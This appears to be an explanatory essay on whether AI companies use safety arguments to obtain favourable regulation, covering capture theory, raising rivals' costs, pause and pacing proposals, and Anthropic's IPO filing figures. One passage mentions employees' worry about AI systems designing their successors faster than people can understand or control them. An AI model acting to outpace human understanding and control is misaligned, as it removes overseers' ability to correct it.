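# Are AI companies using safety arguments to win favourable regulation?

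## What does the claim say, and what would count as regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea in the twentieth century, largely from the American regulation of railways, airlines and broadcasting. Since 2023, critics have applied it to artificial intelligence, accusing leading AI companies of warning about catastrophe in order to get rules that protect them from competitors and from stricter limits. Governments get much of their information about the most capable models from these companies, which makes the accusation both plausible and hard to check.

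A commenter posting as David T made a short version of the claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. The comment appeared under titotal's *Motivation gaps* (2024), a post on why outside criticism of the movement is so often hostile and careless. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had commented that some people have an immense financial incentive to keep worries about AI from gaining political power. David T replied that the incentive was still fairly small, and that the big technology companies most threatened by "AI pause" advocacy were treating general "AI safety" arguments as "an opportunity to achieve regulatory capture".

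When Greenblatt asked for the reason, David T pointed to company leaders' open enthusiasm for regulation. David T argued that if the leaders had seen safety lobbying as a threat, they would more likely have said that their technology was too far from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) to need rules, or that others were exaggerating the risks. Greenblatt offered other explanations, including sincere concern. David T agreed that these played a part but maintained the "fairly modest claim" that the leaders currently wanted capture more than they wanted to keep AI risk out of politics.

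David T cited two quotations for this, but only one supports it. Both date from 13 September 2023, when technology executives met US senators to discuss AI. Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year, plainly asked for a regulator when he told reporters, "It's important for us to have a referee", according to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk says AI ‘referee’ needed after tech CEOs meet US lawmakers*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was defending his company's practice of giving models away. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023) records that he had just observed that the next leading open-source model came from Abu Dhabi, and that he wanted American companies to set the technical standard that the world uses. He also said that Congress should engage with AI, which is much weaker than asking for a regulator.

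Meta's later conduct fits the commenter's theory even less well. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes 2024 press reporting that described a loose lobbying campaign led by Meta and IBM. Its message was that AI is more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from America. David T had said that a company that felt threatened would talk much like this.

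Top US officials have since made the accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance said AI companies' pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026). Not every accuser alleges bad faith. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* allows that Anthropic's chief executive may have benevolent intentions but still asks who would benefit.

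### Existential risk, pauses and pacing

Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. "AI safety" is a much broader term. In 2023, Zuckerberg used "safety" to refer to usage policies, published model documentation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. So a company can promote safety without endorsing the idea that AI might end humanity. The forum comment was about "general" safety arguments.

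A pause is a halt, for a set time or until conditions are met, to the training of more capable AI models. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Some researchers want far more. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier AI development in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. How badly a pause would hurt a company depends on which kind is meant.

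Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it the centre of the debate with an essay in September 2026, and has said that it does not mean stopping. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in July that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. This definition does not specify the length of the delay, though a delay of several years would be hard to tell from a pause and one of a few weeks would change little.

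So a company that backs pacing has not necessarily accepted a pause. David T's theory would predict that companies embrace safety measures that stop short of a pause. But a company that thought a pause unworkable would do the same.

### Four claims in one

The forum comment combines four claims that need different evidence. Three are about the companies' situation and conduct. The fourth, which the word "capture" implies, is about the effect on everyone else.

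| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause would hurt these companies | Revenue, investment and share prices that depend on ever more capable models | Companies that could live off existing models, or would gain if a halt froze their rivals too |
| They promote safety arguments | Testimony, public statements and lobbying that stress grave risks | Statements and lobbying that play the risks down |
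| They do so to get favourable rules | Internal documents; proposals that fit their own strengths; a change of position once a rule starts to cost them | Support for rules that cost them more than their rivals |
| The resulting rules harm the public | Less competition with no matching gain in safety, or protection weaker than the public needs | Rules that reduce harm by enough to justify their cost |

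The accusation is mostly about purpose, which is also the hardest part to establish. The dispute is over whether companies' interests explain why some of their leaders talk about danger. Even proof of purpose would show only that a company attempted capture. The attempt may fail because the legislature rejects the bill. The company may also get exactly the law it wanted, for selfish reasons, and that law may leave the public better off.

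### When influence becomes capture

That last possibility follows from the definition of capture in Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on US AI policy. Under this definition, capture occurs when a policy outcome contravenes the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The study lists 15 mechanisms, including ordinary lobbying, campaign donations, hiring former officials, funding academics and setting the policy agenda.

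Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a result that is bad for the public. A bad law that industry did not influence is a policy failure, but not capture. Lobbying counts as capture only if it succeeds in producing such a result. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that the companies have.

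Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. For them capture requires "the intent and action of the industry itself", and anyone who alleges it ought to show three things:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that someone could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate industry action effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

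Carpenter and Moss set a high bar because they think scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so people who look for winners nearly always find some. One of their examples is a US workplace standard on cotton dust. An economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that the firms now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the standard's stability might equally reflect inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American law. The same caution applies to The American Conservative's question about who benefits, because the answer can show only a motive.

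Both definitions depend on the public interest, which is hard to pin down. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested using the intent of existing statutes as a benchmark, so that capture happens when special interests push policy away from what the legislature meant. This benchmark is much less useful for AI than for an established agency, because the fight over AI is largely about what the statute should say. Someone who thinks existential risk is substantial may see a strict law on training as overdue protection, while someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will see it purely as a barrier to competition. They could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture had occurred.

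Looser definitions avoid the problem but count more activity as capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defined capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, every effective lobbying campaign counts, including those by charities and trade unions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses "corporate capture" for a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people, and sorts press reports into patterns of it. Counting cases this way reveals something about influence, but it will include cases where Carpenter and Moss would want much more evidence of capture.

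Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss distinguish cases where the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one, from cases where industry has weakened a rule that still does some good. They expect the milder kind to be common. If they are right, proof that AI companies had shaped a safety law to favour themselves would be a reason to repair the law, and a reason to scrap it only in the worst cases.

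### Strict rules and weak rules

The term "regulatory capture" is used for two opposite kinds of conduct. In one, capture by strict rules, established firms seek demanding rules that keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. The usual example is licensing, which in AI would mean that a company needed a government's permission to train or release a model. A licence that is only a nuisance to an established firm may keep a new one out of the market.

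In capture by weak rules, firms get rules softened, delayed, blocked or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture and think it accounts for much of what is plausibly capture in recent decades. One of its tools is preemption, in which a federal law or order stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules. If the federal rule is weak, preemption removes stronger state rules and leaves little in their place.

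Wei and colleagues observe that most people who speak of regulatory capture in AI mean capture that leads to strict rules, but the experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules. David T's comment also refers to capture through strict rules, since it took enthusiasm for regulation as the warning sign.

The difference matters because evidence for one form can be evidence against the other. If a company lobbies to defeat a licensing bill, that weakens the accusation that it wants licences to shut out rivals and strengthens the accusation that it wants no effective oversight. An accuser who counts both support for strict rules and opposition to them as capture has made an accusation that no conduct could refute. Accusers can avoid this by saying beforehand which form they are alleging, against which company and over which rule.

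A company's general support for regulation does not show which form of capture is occurring, or whether either is. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The railroads had reason to like the commission because it was weak. Carpenter and Moss, who retell the episode, add that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected, not that the commission went on to serve the railroads.

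The technology industry's past conduct gives some reason to look at weak rules first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of a central AI regulator, describes the industry as remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes an all-out industry push to avoid regulation. Its author belongs to the AI safety community and has a side in the argument, but the two accounts agree on this point even though their writers want different things. A few AI companies may still have broken with the habit.

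### Which companies "Big Tech" covers

"Big Tech" usually means Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but the accusation is mainly about frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The three usual examples are Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as start-ups outside the Big Tech group.

These three mainly sell access to closed models, whose trained parameters they don't release. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Meta did so with Llama 2 in 2023, though Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta was not zealous about it and did not release everything. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one directly threatens a company that depends on selling access. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes the open-source side accusing closed-model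 companies of seeking capture, while advocates of a pause accuse them of hypocrisy.

Chipmakers and cloud companies make money by supplying AI developers. Nvidia sells processors to both kinds of developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centres where developers train and run models. Google also builds models, so a single rule may help one of its divisions and hurt another. Investors have a stake too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs start-ups, and Nvidia both joined the 2024 campaign against strict safety rules.

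Their leaders still disagreed in September 2026. Altman endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies, and Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, as The Indian Express reported. A licensing requirement that reduced the number of developers might suit one of the closed-model companies, but Nvidia would lose customers and so has little reason to want one.

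## How can a safety rule profit the company that asks for it?

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors more. Critics of the AI companies take this idea mainly from three economic texts that long predate proposals to license AI models.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, holds that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" it covers, and is designed and operated mainly for that industry's benefit. In Stigler's account, industries get regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and money. Each voter usually loses too little to make it worth learning about the regulation, let alone fighting it, while the industry gains enough to justify a campaign. Stigler accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they cover, but thought them exceptional.

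Stigler also wanted to explain why an industry would ask for rules when it could ask for cash. The American quota on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But a cash subsidy would have drawn in new refineries, each claiming a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, which would keep competitors out.

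*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can gain by making business more expensive for its competitors. A firm that cuts prices to ruin a rival loses money at once and may never get it back. Raising the rival's costs is safer because the rival sells less straight away, even if it stays in business, and the firm can charge more or take some of its customers. In one mining case, an industry-wide wage agreement did more harm to small firms that relied on labour than to large firms that relied on machinery. Salop and Scheffman list government regulations among the possible methods, and remark that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

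Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the coalitions behind such rules. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed bars on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same laws because they gained customers when bars were closed. Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared economists would get rid of those rules. Yandle concluded that a carefully designed rule could protect firms from competition and technological change while the public believed that it served only the public interest.

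The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance of AI to government regulation, has applied Yandle's theory to AI safety, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because the heads of some AI companies make the moral case themselves, which the bootleggers did not. R Street allows for this, saying that such alliances "need not be cynical" and can arise because people in an industry share the campaigners' concerns. But it thinks smaller firms suffer either way.

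### Five possible gains

The simplest gain comes from compliance costs that are about the same for firms of any size. If every developer must employ a security team, commission tests and publish reports, the largest developer spreads the expense over the most customers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can bear the cost of US approval requirements far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman argued that even rules that do good on balance can have this effect. Yandle's account suggests that regulators choose such rules anyway because a simple requirement that covers everyone is easier to enforce, gives officials fewer chances to make a mistake and sounds fair.

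A licensing rule can keep newcomers out however much money they have. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while trucking freight grew immensely. Econlib's opinion piece *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* describes Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency as a barrier of this kind. But Stigler also found that occupations whose members mostly work for businesses were less likely to need a licence, because employers had reason to oppose it. Companies that buy AI services in bulk would have a similar reason to oppose a licence that raised prices, and they can organise far more easily than ordinary consumers.

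A company can also gain if the law requires everyone to do what the company already does. Yandle recounts that in the thirteenth century London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to change. The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring every developer to run the kind of test that one company had designed for its own models.

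In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) to influence the law. But part of their argument is about avoiding existing rules. Companies can use privacy technologies, such as encryption and synthetic data, to try to put their data handling outside the scope of those rules. A standard based on one firm's practice might likewise be too easy to meet, which would be regulatory capture through weak rules.

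A rule that replaces liability or state law can profit a company even if no rival suffers. Under liability law, people harmed by a product can sue, and the company cannot know in advance how much it will have to pay. A statute that treated compliance as a full defence would replace that open-ended risk with a predictable expense. A federal law that preempted state laws would replace many sets of requirements with one. *Law Proofing the Future* objects to technology-specific statutes partly because they displace general law, including tort law, which lets people recover damages for harm. R Street describes a more defensive motive, in which companies enter the political process because they expect costlier regulation if they stay out.

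A law that lowers liability might benefit small developers too, so a large company's support for it is poor evidence that the company wants to exclude them. R Street notes that companies can also use their expertise to shape the legal definitions of developers and users, which determine who bears the cost. A company that builds models may prefer a law that requires the firms adapting its models to do the testing.

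A slowdown could preserve a leading company's advantage. According to R Street, technical leadership in AI has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A company in the lead has to keep spending to stay there, and a general halt would let it spend less. But if followers may keep improving their models up to the leader's level, the lead shrinks for as long as the slowdown lasts. The leader keeps its advantage only if the rule stops every company from improving its models or exempts the leader.

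### When the gain exceeds the cost

Salop and Scheffman worked out the condition for profit in a model with one dominant firm and many small rivals. The dominant firm sells whatever its rivals do not:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, D(p) is the amount customers buy at price p, and S(p, a) is the amount rivals supply at that price when the cost-raising measure has strength a. A stronger measure makes rivals supply less, so the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. Its own costs may also rise, but the measure raises its profit if, at the original output, the price rises by more than its average cost.

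The size of the price rise depends on how customers respond and on the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The dominant firm gains nothing if customers would stop buying at any higher price. But if customers have little choice and barriers already keep newcomers out, even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits.

A safety audit is a fixed cost, the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. It therefore does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, and it gives rivals no direct reason to raise prices. It helps the dominant firm mainly by driving some rivals out of the market or discouraging others from entering. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs, and they extend it to fixed ones. Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is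 likely to be fixed, so the case for a strategic motive depends heavily on whether rivals would leave or stay out.

A frontier AI company profits from a safety rule if its margin on the business the rule keeps from rivals exceeds its compliance cost plus the revenue it loses to delay, minus any spending the delay saves.

Whether a safety rule profits the company that asks for it depends on the details, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with sales of $50 billion and 25% for a firm with sales of $200 million. Suppose also that the large firm keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying to serve the customer, and loses $10 million for each day its yearly model release is delayed.

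| What happens (invented figures) | Margin on business gained | Compliance cost | Lost to delay | Large firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small firm closes and the large firm wins all its customers | $80 million | $50 million | $0 | Gains $30 million |
| The small firm closes and the large firm wins a quarter of its business | $20 million | $50 million | $0 | Loses $30 million |
| The rule exempts the small firm, which stays open | $0 | $50 million | $0 | Loses $50 million |
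| The small firm closes, the large firm wins all its customers, and the rule delays the large firm's release by ten days | $80 million | $50 million | $100 million | Loses $70 million |

Even in the most favourable case, a three-day delay cancels the gain. A rule requiring a long government review before release is therefore a doubtful investment for a company that earns its money from new models, unless the review delays its rivals for longer.

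The example understates one possible gain. If the small firm would have grown to $5 billion in annual sales, keeping it out could be worth up to $2 billion a year to the large firm, so a company that fears future competitors has more reason to want the rule than its present market share suggests. But comparing the cost of compliance with revenue may exaggerate the burden on a start-up, which can pay with its investors' money. A frontier company's most dangerous rivals are also often other frontier companies, which can afford $50 million as easily as it can. And a national rule might not cover foreign competitors, in which case it would raise costs for the company that asked for it but not for them.

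Exempting small firms removes most of the advantage that large firms gain from fixed compliance costs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested applying frontier rules to developers whose annual spending on AI research, or total use of computing power, exceeds a threshold. A small start-up would then pay nothing to comply and might attract customers from larger firms that had to pay. Firms just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage. In the invented example, a developer with sales of $1 billion would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance, so the large firm might still benefit from that developer's higher relative costs.

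Stigler expected politics to favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler named two other limits on what an industry can get from the state. Official procedures cause expensive delays, and outsiders gain a say in the industry's decisions. A company that asked for an AI regulator would have to consider all these limits when deciding whether regulation was worth seeking.

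### Are AI safety rules unusually open to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in the journal *AI and Society*, argued that AI companies are using safety arguments to win favourable regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Metcalf on three features of the industry: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also points to moral panic, meaning public fear out of proportion to the danger.

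The information gap is the most convincing reason. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to firms with greater expertise. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which Metcalf criticises, proposed that governments set the goals and private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies. It acknowledges that these regulators might help their customers cheat on the goals, and that competition among them might fail if only two or three companies built a particular type of AI.

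Yet drug and aircraft makers also know more than their regulators, so this gap in knowledge does not set AI apart as much as it would have to for Metcalf's argument to hold. The gap also does not favour strict rules in particular, since a company can use its better information to persuade a regulator that a test is unnecessary.

Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry could invest more in seeking legislation, and a handful of AI companies can coordinate a campaign more easily than thousands of small ones. But R Street's figures on changing leadership and falling prices indicate a competitive market. R Street treats that competition as a motive for regulatory capture, because firms under pressure may turn to the state for protection. Critics can therefore cite either concentration or competition to support the same suspicion, which makes the argument hard to test.

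Other powerful groups also have an interest in AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, financial services, lawyers and media companies among those whose economic interests AI may threaten. Some of them might influence a regulator to act against the developers.

Rapid technological change could help or hurt a company that obtained a favourable rule. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that early regulation may lock in early designs and entrench the firms that use them. But Yandle observed that new technology can leave companies "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them". The American telephone company AT&T had a protected monopoly over a network of wires. When microwave, computer and satellite technology created more promising businesses, its regulated status barred it from entering them. An AI company that won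 a licensing system built around today's training methods would run the same risk, probably much sooner.

Public fear of AI does offer the kind of cause that Yandle's coalitions need. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% said the same of the benefits. But the term "moral panic" assumes that the fear is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. The AI Accountability Lab found that the most common narratives in its capture cases were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and companies can make those arguments without public fear. Metcalf's reasons make it likely that companies will influence AI policy, but they give much less reason to expect that the rules will be too strict.

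### From motive to conduct

The theory shows that a company could have a motive to seek a safety rule, but not that any company acted on it. The theory is also weaker as a general account of regulation than its fame suggests. An essay in ProMarket that admires Stigler's article says the article's most famous line "overclaims".

Stigler's evidence was mixed. He examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing business to them. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railroad stations could carry only half as much as a truck that served one, which is hard to explain except as protection for railroads. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads specialised in long hauls, on which trucks competed less. They were also looser where the roads were better, which is consistent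 with states trying to prevent damage to highways in the public interest. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks. Stigler also tested his theory on occupational licensing, but admitted that those results were not robust.

A rule can raise a company's profits and also serve the public. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory to study developers of base models and the firms that adapt those models for particular uses. In their model, badly designed minimum requirements could reduce overall safety, because the base developers relied on the adapting firms' legal duties and did less themselves. Better-designed rules could improve safety and leave both kinds of firm better off, in which case the companies' gain would not be a sign of regulatory capture.

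Firms sometimes ask for rules even when a barrier to entry would hurt them. During the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that challengers were also asking governments to intervene. They might have hoped for rules that bound only the leaders, or they might have been worried about the technology. A company could ask governments to require licences because it wanted fewer competitors or because it feared a catastrophe, and the economic theory alone cannot show which motive it had.

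## What would a pause cost the AI companies?

David T described the big technology companies as the ones an AI pause would most threaten, which is true of some companies and some pauses. A halt to training would stop a company from building its next model, while a ban on selling models would also take away its current revenue. The companies also differ in how long a pause they could withstand.

### What each proposal would stop

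In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed a training halt of at least six months, which would have left existing models on sale. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Musk, signed the letter and wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs would not stop voluntarily.

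In that announcement, from early 2026, Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. This was a different kind of halt, because companies could still have trained new models on the machines they already had.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The statement contains no date and no limit on computing power. A company could keep training and selling better models as long as nobody thought them close to superintelligence, so the prohibition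 would threaten future profits much more than current ones.

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 would go further by permanently banning the development and deployment of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set its rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The pause has no fixed end date, and Congress would have to create the regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, before the pause could end.

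The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already on sale. The ban on deployment would then cost companies their existing business, which the 2023 letter's proposal would not have affected.

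Five days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, attracted far more attention with a post announcing his resignation from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The post had more than 150 million views within two days, but Forlini (2026) complained that it did not tell people what to do about the danger. Coxon did urge other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) adds that he hoped the labs would now be more willing to cooperate on pacing.

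Many of Coxon's former colleagues seem to want pacing too. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, or S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter, and was about 13 times the figure a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but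 about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of investors' convertible notes. Without that charge, the company would have lost about $10 billion.

Anthropic's largest obligation is to pay for computing power, and press reports gave very different totals for it. The October filing left the total blank (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026), so journalists added up the individual contracts. The New Republic (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave $475 billion over the next decade, mostly in agreements that Anthropic cannot cancel. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reported a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. The larger figure includes contracts that Anthropic can cancel, such as one with SpaceX that it can end from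 2027 with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic gave its own total in the November amendments. By 10 November it was $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of the payments are due by the end of 2030, and some run to 2045, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

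A pause would not cancel these bills. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports, for instance, that Anthropic's contract with Google requires it to pay the difference if it uses less than it promised. If a pause held sales at their third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. Marketing and partner fees took about a fifth of revenue in the first half of 2026. If they took the same share during a pause, the company would have about $55 billion left to pay the $70.7 billion due in the first year, a gap of roughly $16 billion.

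Anthropic could easily afford six months without training. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), and expected to raise about $85 billion more by selling shares. But from late 2027 to the end of 2030, its bills would average about $117 billion a year, and its yearly shortfall, not counting staff pay, would grow to more than $60 billion. A four-year pause would therefore use up nearly all its money unless its suppliers agreed to new terms.

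That calculation holds only if customers would keep paying the same amount for the same models, and recent experience suggests they would not. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by the October filing came from models less than six months old. The price of processing text with AI had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. Customers would have less reason to leave an ageing model if nobody was allowed to build a newer one, but competitors could still cut prices.

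A pause would also free some of Anthropic's computing capacity to sell. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers. Training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models took most of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic said customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. If that remained true, a halt to training would let it move machines from research to paying work and earn more revenue from the computing it already rents.

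### The value of AI that builds AI

A long pause would do more damage to Anthropic's plans for growth than to its current sales. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The company valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay, and from April that value exceeded its monthly payroll, excluding pay in shares. List prices overstate what this use costs Anthropic and are a poor measure of what it gains. But the company told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that this was "further strengthening our leadership position".

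In Anthropic's video for investors, transcribed by the software developer Willison, co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train the same model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 25, or lets the company use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. The multipliers build on one another, and Brown expected Claude to eventually find them by itself.

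The effect of a pause would therefore depend on what it stopped. If it stopped only large training runs, Anthropic could keep collecting multipliers and release a much stronger model when the pause ended. If it stopped AI systems from doing AI research, it would remove what the newsletter thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, calls the company's core business plan. The employees who signed the July petition were worried about this kind of research, in which AI systems design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

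Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. According to thezvi, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. The rest of Amodei's pacing plan would have to apply across the industry. An evaluator costs far less than a delayed model, so Anthropic promised the cheap measure unconditionally and the expensive ones only if its competitors joined in. But thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company that used fear mainly to impress investors would have had little reason to play down either.

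### Companies with other sources of income

OpenAI also depends mainly on selling AI, but it has put off its share sale until 2027, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for it. Its Stargate infrastructure project is priced at $500 billion, though CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

Google and Meta can fall back on advertising, and Google also has a cloud business, but both would still have paid for data centres that a pause left partly idle. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Meta's other shareholders could do little to change its response to a pause, since Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes.

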